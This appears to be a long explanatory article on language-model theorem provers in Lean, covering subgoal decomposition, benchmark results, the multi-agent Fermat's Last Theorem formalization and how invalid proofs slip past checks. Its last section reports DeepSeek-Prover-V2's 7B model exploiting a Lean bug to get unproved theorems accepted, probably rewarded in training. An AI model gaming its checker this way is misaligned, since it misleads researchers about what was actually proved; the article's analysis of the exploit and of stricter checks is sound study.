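Splitting the false subgoal 10a ≤ 28a² further doesn't help either, because any set of subgoals that implies a false statement must include a false one. Every decomposition that passes the assembly check therefore contains another false subgoal, which the system will also fail to prove and may split in turn, until it reaches the depth limit. Meanwhile, it may waste effort proving dozens of true subgoals in the same branch.

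### Finding out that a subgoal is false

The simplest remedy is to have a language model judge whether the subgoal is true, as Hilbert does after its prover fails. The model returns yes or no, with a justification and a suggested repair. As soon as it rejects one subgoal, Hilbert cancels its checks of the others, because Varambally and colleagues found that such an error often indicates a deeper fault in the sketch, and correcting that fault may change the remaining subgoals.

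Other systems check subgoals earlier. *MechMath* (2026) reviews every subgoal it extracts from a failed proof, first with Lean for correct syntax and then for logical soundness, because a flawed approach to the proof can produce flawed subgoals. After certain tactics, such as induction, the prover in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) asks a language model whether any of the new subgoals has a counterexample. The prompt includes examples of unprovable goals, such as a < a with no premises.

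All these judgments can be wrong. A proof that the subgoal is false cannot be, and for 10a ≤ 28a² such a proof is short:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ a : ℝ, 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h (1 / 10)
  norm_num at h1
```

The first line states that the inequality fails for at least one real a. The proof assumes that the inequality holds for every real a, substitutes a = 1/10, and uses `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation, to derive a contradiction.

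The prover in *h1* (2026) can answer a theorem with a disproof of this kind, which Lean's kernel checks like any other proof. Its instructions require a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation, and warn against concluding that a statement is false because the model can't find a proof. They also require the model to negate the entire theorem, including its hypotheses. In the example, this means proving that the inequality fails for some a. The stronger claim that it fails for every a is also false.

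It is unclear how often this helps. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a prover for TLA+, a language for specifying computer systems, that tried to prove the negation of every subgoal and rejected the decomposition if it succeeded. In experiments, this found no bad subgoals that the existing checks had missed. The paper suggests that the model rarely proposed trivially false subgoals, or that decompositions containing them already failed to establish the parent claim. The second explanation can't hold in general, because the false subgoal 10a ≤ 28a² passes the assembly check. Another possibility is that the system could disprove only the most obvious falsehoods.

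When the system knows or suspects that a subgoal is false, it has to revise the sketch, and the total work depends on how much it discards. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for proofs about the timing of real-time software, uses the proof assistant Rocq, where `admit` works like `sorry`. If it has proved subgoal A but not subgoal B, it can replace B with C and D and keep the proof of A. Hilbert prompts the reasoner to leave everything before the faulty subgoal unchanged, but in the published pseudocode the prover then attempts all the subgoals again. Each finished piece that a revision discards moves the expected work from n/p towards n/pⁿ.

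A subgoal can also be true without bringing the system closer to a proof. *LEAP* (2026) gives an example in which a subgoal restates the goal two levels above it. Lean accepts this, and without a language model to review the decompositions, the system looped until its budget ran out. It failed in all eight attempts at the problem.

### Where Hilbert's searches fail

Varambally and colleagues recorded the last stage that Hilbert reached on each PutnamBench problem it failed to solve. The totals are consistent with the run that made one attempt per problem.

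| Last stage before failure | gpt-oss-120b as reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a sketch | 497 (87%) | 79 (27%) |
| Assembling the sketch from its subgoals | 68 (12%) | 81 (28%) |
| Writing short proofs of subgoals | 6 (1%) | 130 (45%) |

With gpt-oss-120b, Hilbert rarely reached the stage of proving subgoals. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, just over half of the failures also came while Hilbert was writing or assembling a sketch. In the other 45%, a sketch had passed the assembly check, but Hilbert couldn't prove all of the sketch's subgoals.

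The breakdown doesn't show how many failures false subgoals caused. A failure in the last row could come from a false subgoal that the reasoner wrongly approved or from a true subgoal that was too hard. If the reasoner recognized that a subgoal was false, Hilbert would have returned to the sketch, and the search might have ended there instead.

Hilbert did not return a wrong proof in any of these 861 cases. A bad step in an unchecked chain of reasoning leads to a wrong answer that looks right, whereas in Hilbert it leads to a failed search or a successful one that uses more tokens. With the stronger prover, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Flash raised the average number of tokens per successful miniF2F proof from 0.9 million to 3.3 million, but Lean still accepted every one of those proofs. On PutnamBench, the average was 24.4 million even with Pro.

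## How much of the success is due to decomposition?

Hilbert's depth experiment could not separate the effect of decomposition from the effects of a general-purpose reasoner, many more model calls, and repair from Lean's error messages. A recursive prover adds all three, and any of them could raise the score without decomposition.

### One procedure, two reasoners

Hilbert solved 462 of the 660 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and 88 with gpt-oss-120b, using the same procedure and the same prover model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. The prover had solved 86 of 644 problems by itself, using repeated attempts and error messages. With the weaker reasoner, Hilbert's sketching and reassembling therefore did no better than the prover alone.

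The figure of 462 exaggerates the gap between the reasoners, because Varambally and colleagues retried problems many times to reach it and did not track the computation. With one attempt per problem, Gemini scored 55.9% and the other reasoner 13.3%. Gemini's successful proofs still took over 20 times as many model calls on average. But Gemini also solved more problems for the same amount of computation, so the extra calls can't fully explain the gap.

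This result shows that splitting isn't enough. A procedure for proving subgoals can't help Hilbert if its reasoner rarely produces a usable sketch, which was the usual problem with gpt-oss-120b. But the result doesn't show that a strong reasoner could do without splitting, because the reasoner does much more than split theorems, and replacing it changes almost everything except the prover model. The missing experiment would have Gemini 2.5 Pro write and repair whole proofs with as many tokens as Hilbert used.

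Without decomposition, Gemini might well have struggled. Varambally and colleagues cite a study in which human graders found that reasoning models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language, while the best public prover model solved 13% in Lean. They say decomposition bridges this gap because the reasoner can work out the mathematics and the prover can write Lean for short claims. If so, the reasoner and decomposition depend on each other, and no fixed share of the score can be credited to either.

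### Whole proofs with repair

Goedel-Prover-V2 provides the strongest evidence for writing whole proofs. By default, the model can make up to two corrections when Lean rejects a proof, using its earlier reasoning and the error messages. With 32 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, it solved 43 problems without repair and 57 with it. It needed 184 attempts per problem to reach 86. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 20 times larger and learned to plan subgoals, solved 22 with 32 attempts per problem.

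The miniF2F results allow a fairer comparison between repair and extra attempts. A plain attempt may use up to 30,000 tokens, while an attempt with repair may use up to 40,000, including both corrections. With repair, 32 attempts solved 90.4% of the test set, compared with 89.8% for 64 plain attempts, which had a 50% higher combined token limit. The 0.6-point difference in solve rate is no larger than the variation between runs.

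A longer experiment in *Goedel-Prover-V2* is more convincing. With up to five corrections per attempt and a limit of 128,000 tokens, 32 attempts solved 92.7% of the problems, slightly more than 8,192 attempts without correction. Removing Lean's error messages lowered the score considerably, so the gain came from the messages and not only from more tries.

Decomposition still played a part in the model's training. When a proof attempt failed, a program used Lean's `extract_goal` tactic to turn the attempt's unsolved subgoals into new practice problems. Since some of these were false, the training set also included their negations. At test time, the developers also tried extracting the unsolved part of a failed proof, proving it separately and inserting the new proof into the original. This raised miniF2F scores by one or two percentage points for a given budget.

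### A simple agent close to Hilbert's score

A general-purpose model with a repair loop can do much better on PutnamBench than Goedel-Prover-V2. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes AxProverBase, which has no separate stage for sketching, extracting subgoals or splitting them again. The model proposes a proof, Lean checks it, and a second model call checks for cheating, such as a changed theorem statement. If the proof fails, the model updates its short notes and tries again. With Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 50 rounds, AxProverBase solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run per problem, almost the same as Hilbert's 55.9%.

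AxProverBase used 4.2 million tokens per problem. The AxProverBase paper gives Hilbert's usage as about 100 times that in one place and as 1,880 million tokens, nearly 450 times as many, in another. Varambally and colleagues' own average for Hilbert's single-attempt run is 24.4 million, but it covers only successful proofs. Hilbert evidently used more tokens, but it is uncertain how many more.

The near tie doesn't prove that splitting is useless, because Opus 4.5 is a newer model than Gemini 2.5 Pro and AxProverBase can search the web, where many Putnam solutions are available. AxProverBase also allows splitting. The model can leave a `sorry` in its proof, and Lean then reports what remains to be proved there. The model can fill the gap in a later round. The main difference from Hilbert is that the model chooses whether to work this way.

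Requena and colleagues tested the components other than decomposition separately on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. Each general-purpose model they tested solved only about 5% of the problems with 20 independent attempts at each. When Opus 4.5 wrote the same number of proofs in each setup, returning error messages to the model improved results the most, followed by notes on earlier attempts and then search tools.

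The repair loop also separated models that had looked equally weak without it, with Claude models proving about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. Mathematical ability explains only part of this gap. Faulty import lines, which load parts of the library, caused 56% of the errors by Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, but hardly any by the Claude models. A model that appears to reason better may therefore just be better at writing code for the current version of Lean.

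### The same model with and without a plan

The most direct evidence for decomposition comes from *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, June 2026), which describes a system built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an openly available general-purpose model. The system first writes a "blueprint", a list of definitions and lemmas that states which earlier results each lemma may use. The same model then tries to prove the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a Mathlib search. If any lemma remains unproved, the system revises the whole blueprint but keeps the lemmas it has already proved.

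Chung and colleagues compared this with other methods that used the same model. The PutnamBench column covers a random sample of 200 problems.

| Method | miniF2F test | PutnamBench sample |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs without tools, 32 attempts | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| Single agent with Lean and Mathlib search, 32 attempts | 97.1% | 54.5% |
| Hilbert, one attempt | 83.6% | – |
| Hilbert with the agent as its prover, one attempt | 84.4% | – |
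| Goedel-Architect, one initial blueprint | 99.2% | 76.0% |

On the PutnamBench sample, adding tools and error messages raised the solve rate by 48 percentage points, and adding the blueprint raised it by another 21.5. Extra computation doesn't explain the second gain. Goedel-Architect solved half of the sample within about 7 million tokens per problem, while the single agent needed several times as many to solve a similar share.

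Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of decomposition. Each of the agent's 32 attempts starts from scratch, whereas Goedel-Architect learns from failed lemmas and keeps the proved ones. A single agent with notes like AxProverBase's might close part of the gap.

The revisions were essential. On all 672 PutnamBench problems, the initial blueprints led to 200 solutions, and up to 16 rounds of revision raised this to 508, or 75.6%. A 1985 Putnam problem shows what a revision can achieve. One lemma in the blueprint said that a polynomial of the form x⁵ + … with five distinct integer roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover used up its budget on this lemma, but its report on the failure suggested splitting the claim into cases:

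- x⁵ has only the root 0.
- x⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- x⁵ + ax = x(x⁴ + a) has at most three.
- x⁵ + axᵏ with k ≥ 2 has 0 as a repeated root.

The revised blueprint had a lemma for each case, and the prover proved all of them in the next round.

Revision also removes false lemmas. The system formally disproved at least one proposed lemma on 292 of the 672 problems, whereas trying to disprove subgoals in the TLA+ experiment found nothing new. For example, one of the system's blueprints included the false lemma that doubling a number appends a zero to its list of binary digits. Mathlib stores the digits in reverse order, so the zero belongs at the front. The prover disproved the lemma with the counterexample 5, and the revision corrected it.

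Hilbert's low score in the table suggests that how a system splits a problem also matters. With this model in both roles, Hilbert scored lower on miniF2F than the single agent. However, Hilbert had one attempt and the agent had 32, and the developers of a competing system ran the test. Still, giving Hilbert the agent as its prover added less than a point, which suggests that Hilbert's sketches were the main obstacle.

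A better plan can also come from a stronger reasoner. Chung and colleagues took nine problems that Goedel-Architect had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. They reran the system a similar number of times, using informal proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro for the initial blueprints, and it solved all nine. They had chosen the problems because of the earlier failures, so more runs alone might have solved some of them, but probably not all.

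The single-blueprint run over all of PutnamBench cost $294, or $0.44 per problem. Chung and colleagues estimate that Hilbert cost about $244 per problem, which matches its average of 24.4 million tokens at $10 per million. The estimate is rough because it applies the average for solved problems to unsolved ones, which probably used more tokens, and seems to price input and output tokens equally, although input tokens are usually cheaper.

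### Harder theorems and larger budgets

In *MerLean-Prover* (May 2026), Li, Zhu and Ren tested plan revision on harder theorems. Their system uses Claude Opus 4.7 without further training. A planning agent lists the statements needed for the theorem, and a second agent proves them one by one in Lean. If the second agent gets stuck on a statement, separate model calls judge whether the statement is true and whether to split it, and the planning agent revises the plan if necessary. For Burnside's theorem on permutation groups of prime degree, the plan grew from 6 statements to 32.

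MerLean-Prover solved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a benchmark at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, though one of the 10 took 40 minutes longer than the four-hour limit. OpenGauss, the best earlier open-source system, solved eight, and general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex solved between three and five. MerLean-Prover also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in a total of 789 minutes. The next-fastest system to solve all 12 took 2,577 minutes.

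These comparisons limit time but not spending. MerLean-Prover's solutions on FormalQualBench cost $118 on average. On the four theorems with a known OpenGauss cost, MerLean-Prover spent 1.4 to 4.6 times as much as OpenGauss. Li and colleagues varied the model but did not test Opus 4.7 without the plan, so part of the advantage over other agents may come from the model. With Claude Haiku, a small model, the system solved two of the four theorems tried. One of these took a nine-statement plan and $26, compared with three statements and $14 with Opus, so a cheaper model can cost more overall if it has to split the proof into more statements.

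The highest PutnamBench scores are even less informative about the effect of decomposition. ByteDance released Seed-Prover 1.5 in December 2025. According to Requena and colleagues, it combines lemma decomposition and informal sketches with repair, library search and a geometry program, and solves 87.9% of PutnamBench with a limit of ten days per problem on an Nvidia H20 chip. The score doesn't separate the effect of decomposition from that of the other components.

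Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page claims that the system solved 637 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. The company says it submitted the results to the benchmark's maintainers for verification before they appeared on the leaderboard on 22 December 2025. An initial run, limited to $100 per problem, solved 500 problems at an average of about $23 each. A second run with a $300 limit solved 137 more at an average of $168 each, including earlier failed attempts.

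Logical Intelligence used more expensive models as well as a larger budget in the second run, and 15 of the additional solutions were to problems whose faulty formal statements Aleph had corrected. Proofs from that run contain 26 theorems and lemmas on average, but the company hasn't published a detailed account of how Aleph produces them.

The table lists the PutnamBench scores with the budgets their developers reported. The benchmark grew from 644 to 672 problems over this period.

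| System | General-purpose model | Solved | Reported budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with repair | None | 13.4% | 184 attempts per problem |
| Hilbert, one attempt | gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% | 2.0 million tokens per solved problem |
| AxProverBase | Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | 4.2 million tokens per problem |
| Hilbert, one attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.9% | 24.4 million tokens per solved problem |
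| Goedel-Architect | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | $0.44 per problem |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | ByteDance's own | 87.9% | Ten H20 days per problem |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs, four attempts | DeepSeek-V4 models | 88.8% | $1.65 per solved problem |
| Aleph Prover | Not disclosed | 94.8% | $54 per solved problem |

By June 2026, some systems had passed 99%, according to Chung and colleagues. PutnamBench can therefore no longer distinguish between the strongest provers.

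### Two views of the evidence

The best argument against decomposition is that stronger models keep making it unnecessary. In 2022, draft-sketch-prove needed sketches to solve 39% of the miniF2F test set. Goedel-Prover-V2 solves over 92% by writing whole proofs. AxProverBase nearly matched Hilbert on PutnamBench using a newer model and a repair loop. Many higher-scoring systems also have better models or larger budgets. On this view, elaborate decomposition procedures only make up for what current models can't yet do.

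The strongest evidence for decomposition is that it helps even when the model stays the same and token counts favour the simpler method. The gain was also larger on harder problems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Goedel-Architect beat the single agent by 2 points on miniF2F and by over 21 on PutnamBench. MerLean-Prover solved twice as many doctoral-level theorems as the best general coding agents, though it may have used a stronger model.

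These views are compatible. A better model can prove longer theorems without outside help, so a benchmark that once required splitting may no longer need it. For theorems just beyond the model's reach, the Goedel-Architect experiment suggests that splitting is a better use of tokens than starting again, if the system can revise a bad plan.

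## What happens when the tree grows to tens of thousands of theorems?

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote it in Lean in 11 days. The proof contains 29,511 theorems, whereas MerLean-Prover's plan for Burnside's theorem had 32 statements. A project this large can fail even if every proof in it is valid. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

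### The proof the agents followed

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, together with a companion paper that he wrote with Richard Taylor. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a technical report on the run, the agents followed an exposition of it by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. The argument assumes that there is a counterexample with a prime exponent p and derives a contradiction in four steps:

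1. The counterexample defines an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) known as the Frey curve.
2. Results by Barry Mazur show that the curve's mod p representation, which describes some of its symmetries, is irreducible. This means that it doesn't break up into simpler parts.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that it corresponds to a modular form, a type of highly symmetric function. This step starts from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell.
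4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet shows that the representation must then come from a modular form of one particular kind (a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2). No such form exists.

Mathlib lacked many of the objects in these steps, such as the Jacobians of modular curves, so the agents had to define them and prove their basic properties first. They proved the deep theorems only in the special cases needed for the argument. They also adapted 106 files from two human-written Lean projects, one of which already contained a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

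### Eleven days in August

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, set up the run. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, using an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion output tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem in the final proof. Humans wrote the one-line Lean statement of the goal but no other Lean and no mathematics. Peng occasionally set priorities, with instructions like "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

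| Date (US Eastern time) | Progress |
|---|---|
| 7 August | The run starts in the early hours |
| 8 August | About 2,100 theorems proved |
| 11 August | Step 2 complete |
| 12 August | More than 10,000 theorems proved |
| 14 August | Central part of Ribet's theorem proved |
| 17 August, 11:05 am | Langlands–Tunnell theorem proved in the case needed |
| 17 August, 10:00 pm | Steps 3 and 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem complete |

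The agents finished proving the last two steps and the final theorem in the same minute. They had already derived the upper parts of the tree from lower statements that were still unproved, so proving the last of those statements completed the proof of everything above it.

The finished proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Besides the 29,511 theorems, it contains about 533,000 lemmas local to individual proof files, roughly 18 per theorem.

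The agents were poor at predicting how long a branch would take. On the morning of 11 August, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, which they finished that evening. A step in the Langlands–Tunnell part that they had expected to take weeks took just over two hours, mostly because one agent's earlier proof already contained the hard part in another form. Other estimates were far too low. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, until another noticed that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had expected to take months.

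### Why valid proofs weren't enough

Several attempts before this run failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab whose members built the platform used in the successful run, adds that the agents duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate, come from these failed attempts.

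Lean checks whether a proof establishes a given statement, but not whether someone else has already proved that statement or whether the project needs it. If two agents prove the same lemma, both proofs pass, but the project gains only one lemma. Retrying doesn't help with this duplication, because neither proof has failed.

Agents can also produce valid results that can't be combined directly. Suppose two agents write different definitions of a modular curve and each proves a theorem about their own. Lean accepts both theorems, but nobody can use them together without first proving that the definitions agree. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, identify this as one of two ways agents fail to reach a consensus. The other is that one agent misstates a lemma, and every proof that other agents build on it inherits the mistake.

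The usual way of sharing a Lean project makes matters worse. If many agents fill in `sorry`s in the same files, they interfere with each other's edits. A change to one file also forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it. Some large projects have a maintainer or coordinating agent merge all the changes, but then everyone has to wait for the merges.

### What Prove2Me changed

Peng and his collaborators at Columbia built the Prove2Me platform to avoid these problems. It stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs. The statement ends in `sorry`, and nobody can edit it after publication. To prove it, an agent submits another file containing a theorem of exactly the same type, without `sorry` or new axioms.

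That proof may import other statements on the platform, including ones that are still open. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch. Lean checks it with the assembly check described earlier, except that each subgoal is now a public entry that any agent can work on. An agent working on a subgoal never has to compile the theorem above it. When all the subgoals have proofs, the platform automatically marks the parent as proved.

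These links form a graph that shows which statements are open and what depends on them. The agents in the Fermat run used this graph to decide what to prove next, so they didn't have to remember the state of the whole project. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, and agents are instructed to search these descriptions before posting anything new.

The platform also accepts disproofs. In a smaller project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about networks proved in 2019, one agent's sketch relied on a false statement. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first then posted a version with the missing boundary condition, which completed the branch.

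In the Fermat run, agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early, but the reviews were fallible. About an hour and a half before the end, after another agent objected to a lemma, the agent that had approved it rechecked the argument and found that the lemma was false. It had cancelled a multiplication that can't be cancelled. The same mistake is possible on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so equal doubles don't imply equal numbers.

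DAPLab takes the Fermat result as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The failed attempts suggest that the platform helped, but DAPLab built it, and neither the lab's account nor Anthropic's compares the two set-ups with the same model and budget. The platform's other projects have a similar problem. Six agents running on two consumer subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize a textbook in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines. An earlier swarm without Prove2Me used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for another textbook. But the six agents also had newer models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the platform's effect from that of the models.

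Better evidence comes from the part of the Fermat proof that the shared graph didn't cover. Agents could find and import the theorems posted on the platform, but not the lemmas inside each other's proof files. According to an assessment by Claude that Anthropic quotes, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another proof file word for word. About a fifth of all the lines in those files are copies, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Lean accepted every copy. So the duplication that had plagued the earlier attempts remained, but it no longer stopped the project.

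### From separate checks to a single proof

In a tree this large, even a tiny error rate would matter. If one theorem in 10,000 contained an undetected error, about three of the 29,511 would be wrong on average. The chance that all of them were right would be

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁹⁵¹¹ ≈ 5%

When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, it had checked each proof only against the statements that proof imports. Such checks don't rule out circular reasoning. If the proof of A assumes B and the proof of B assumes A, both proofs can pass even though neither statement has been established. That evening, one of the agents warned its human colleagues not to call the theorem formalized until someone had rechecked the whole tree.

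The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning. A day later, it built the entire tree as one Lean project, with a test that fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. The team then ran a second, independently written kernel and comparator, a tool that confirms which statement a proof establishes. The second kernel was a sensible precaution because stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had a bug that could make a bogus proof appear as checked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) demonstrated the bug with a short bogus proof of the same theorem.

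### What Buzzard says is still missing

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with £1 million of public funding over five years. He compiled Anthropic's proof, ran comparator on it, and reported in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that "it checks out". The proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

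Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem itself from the work. He was already 99.9% sure the proof was right, and as far as he can tell, the formalization follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing. He is impressed that agents could formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in 11 days. He expects machines will soon check new research as it appears and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down.

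Buzzard also lists things his own project promised that the agents' proof doesn't provide. He is adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where other people can use them, and writing a document that lets humans explore the proof. He is also formalizing a more modern proof than the agents followed. The agents went further in one respect, because he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

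Other Lean users can't easily build on the agents' version. In the assessment that Anthropic quotes, Claude lists many reasons why Mathlib wouldn't accept it. The files have no comments, and the theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and others are restricted versions that nobody should cite as the general results. The proof is also fragile. When the team moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

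### Formalizing a proof and finding one

Unlike a prover working on an open problem, the agents got the top levels of the tree from the literature, and three decades of scrutiny had made it very likely that every major subgoal was true. By contrast, many of Hilbert's failures on PutnamBench came before it had a working sketch. The Fermat result is therefore much better evidence that agents can fill in a huge tree than that they can devise one.

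The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was already known, but the agents still had to find some of the mathematics themselves, because published proofs leave out many steps and Lean requires all of them. When one agent got stuck on a step in Mazur's argument, it switched from a geometric method to an algebraic one based on a theorem of John Milnor.

In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied decomposition to proofs that had received far less scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, including 121 on problems in theoretical computer science. The Lean proofs for 22 of these problems were still incomplete. Turing Agent, a system that organizes agents running DeepSeek models, finished three of them.

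Turing Agent is stricter than Prove2Me about new subgoals. On Prove2Me, an agent can post a statement before anyone has shown that it would help prove something else. Turing Agent accepts a decomposition only after it passes the assembly check. The system then assigns independent subgoals to different agents, which can split them again under the same rule. It also records useful lemmas and failed attempts, so agents can consult them after their own working history has been shortened.

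The hardest of the three results concerns random logic puzzles. If someone keeps adding random constraints on n yes-or-no variables, the constraints eventually contradict each other. The theorem is that the variance of the number of constraints needed to reach a contradiction grows at most in proportion to n. OpenAI's existing Lean code proved only a weaker bound, proportional to n log n. Turing Agent's proof of the stronger bound has 108 auxiliary claims.

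Another of the three, a companion to the manuscript's main result, was a much smaller achievement because OpenAI's code already contained the central theorem. Turing Agent first planned eight subgoals for the proof, then found that the existing theorem covered them and used it instead. Most of the remaining work was translating between two ways of writing the same formula in Lean.

Turing Agent showed no clear advantage in proving theorems when Chen and colleagues compared it with general coding agents on 248 theorems from two human-written Lean projects. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Turing Agent proved 82.7% of the theorems and Claude Code proved 86.7%. With GLM-5.3, Turing Agent led Claude Code by 2.4 percentage points. The agents could use the projects' own lemmas, so people had already done much of the work of splitting up the proofs, which may explain why further splitting made little difference.

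Turing Agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was tested on translating 143 theorem statements from recent computer science papers into Lean. Of its translations, 61.5% compiled and, according to a language model that reviewed them, kept the original meaning, compared with about 29% for Claude Code.

Even Turing Agent's stricter rule doesn't prevent wasted work. In its proof of the third result, about random hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), the system proved some auxiliary claims that the final argument never uses. The assembly check doesn't test whether every subgoal is necessary.

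## What can be wrong when every proof passes?

Unused auxiliary claims waste effort but are otherwise harmless. It is worse if a finished proof passes but doesn't establish what readers think it does. This can happen because the kernel or the software around it accepts an invalid proof, or because the proof is valid but the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended.

### Proofs that the kernel never saw

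When Ren and colleagues released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025, they reported with surprise that their small 7B model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had not. Its proofs of these problems often used cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The researchers presented this as a skill that the model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and printed two of the proofs.

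On 1 May, a Lean user named Wang Jingting pointed out in the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread that both proofs relied on `apply?`. This tactic, meant for interactive use, searches the library for theorems that might help and lists them. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` so that the user can carry on. The rest of each proof established almost nothing.

Lean normally warns that such a proof uses `sorry`. Over the next two days, Thomas Zhu and other users worked out why DeepSeek's checker had missed the problem. DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9.0, then about ten months old. In that version, combining `apply?` with a certain type-level mismatch suppressed the warning and any later error messages. Lean then dropped the theorem without the kernel approving it. DeepSeek's checker apparently relied on Lean's messages, so it accepted the proof when Lean reported no problem.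 The same combination "proves" that any two natural numbers are equal. Converting cardinal numbers to ordinary ones caused this mismatch, which probably explains why the 7B model made that conversion so often.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the routine checks that might have exposed these proofs. Neither compiling them as an ordinary Lean project nor running lean4checker alone would have exposed them. lean4checker sends compiled theorems through the kernel again, and there was no compiled theorem to send. The command `#print axioms` would have exposed them by returning an error that the theorem didn't exist, rather than by listing `sorryAx`. A homework grader by Rob Lewis, which looks for each required theorem in a submission, also detected that the theorem was missing.

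The main 671B model's scores hardly changed. Users found one invalid proof among the published miniF2F solutions, which DeepSeek later withdrew. It was in the validation half, so the 88.9% score on the test half was unaffected. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran the model's 49 solutions through a stricter checker called SafeVerify, and all of them passed. The 7B model's results were affected more. DeepSeek acknowledged in its revised paper that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

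Other researchers changed their own checks. *LeanTree* (2025) describes a proof-search tool that bans `apply?` by default. *Prover Agent* (2025) reports rerunning one of its baselines to make sure it contained no such proofs.

The model continued this behavior after the bug was reported. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7B model on PutnamBench and inspected the axioms behind every proof that compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`. The table shows how many of these proofs had a hidden gap.

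| Attempts per problem | Plain sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

The tree search spends more of its attempts on plans whose proofs have compiled, so it could plausibly favour a plan that leads to invalid proofs. But Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the search, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this. More attempts produced more invalid proofs with both methods.

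### Could training have rewarded it?

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning rewarded any proof that the checker accepted. If the model couldn't prove a theorem, it could get a reward only if the checker accepted an invalid proof. A commenter in Rute's thread expects any model trained this way to use an exploit once it finds one, because the model can't distinguish the resulting proofs from correct ones.

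The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly good. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, had never seen that model use `apply?`. Zhu at first doubted that the model had found and exploited a Lean bug, but began to think it had because the 7B model used cardinal numbers "completely out of the blue".

The original paper's breakdown of the validation results places the withdrawn miniF2F proof in a category that DeepSeek had solved entirely during training, before the 671B model tried the remaining problems. The faulty checker therefore seems to have accepted at least one invalid proof while DeepSeek was collecting training data, and accepted proofs became examples for the next model.

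Rute reasonably objected in the original thread that the trick works on any theorem, so a model that had really learned it should have used it everywhere. Another user replied that training may have stopped before the trick became widespread in the model's proofs. Only DeepSeek's training records could settle the question.

### Defects in the kernel itself

The kernel worked correctly in the DeepSeek case, but in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two defects that could make the kernel accept a proof of anything, including a contradiction.

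Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July. Exploiting it takes a malicious metaprogram, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. Lean can't forbid metaprograms because tactics are metaprograms too. The developers pointed out that a malicious metaprogram running alongside the kernel already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

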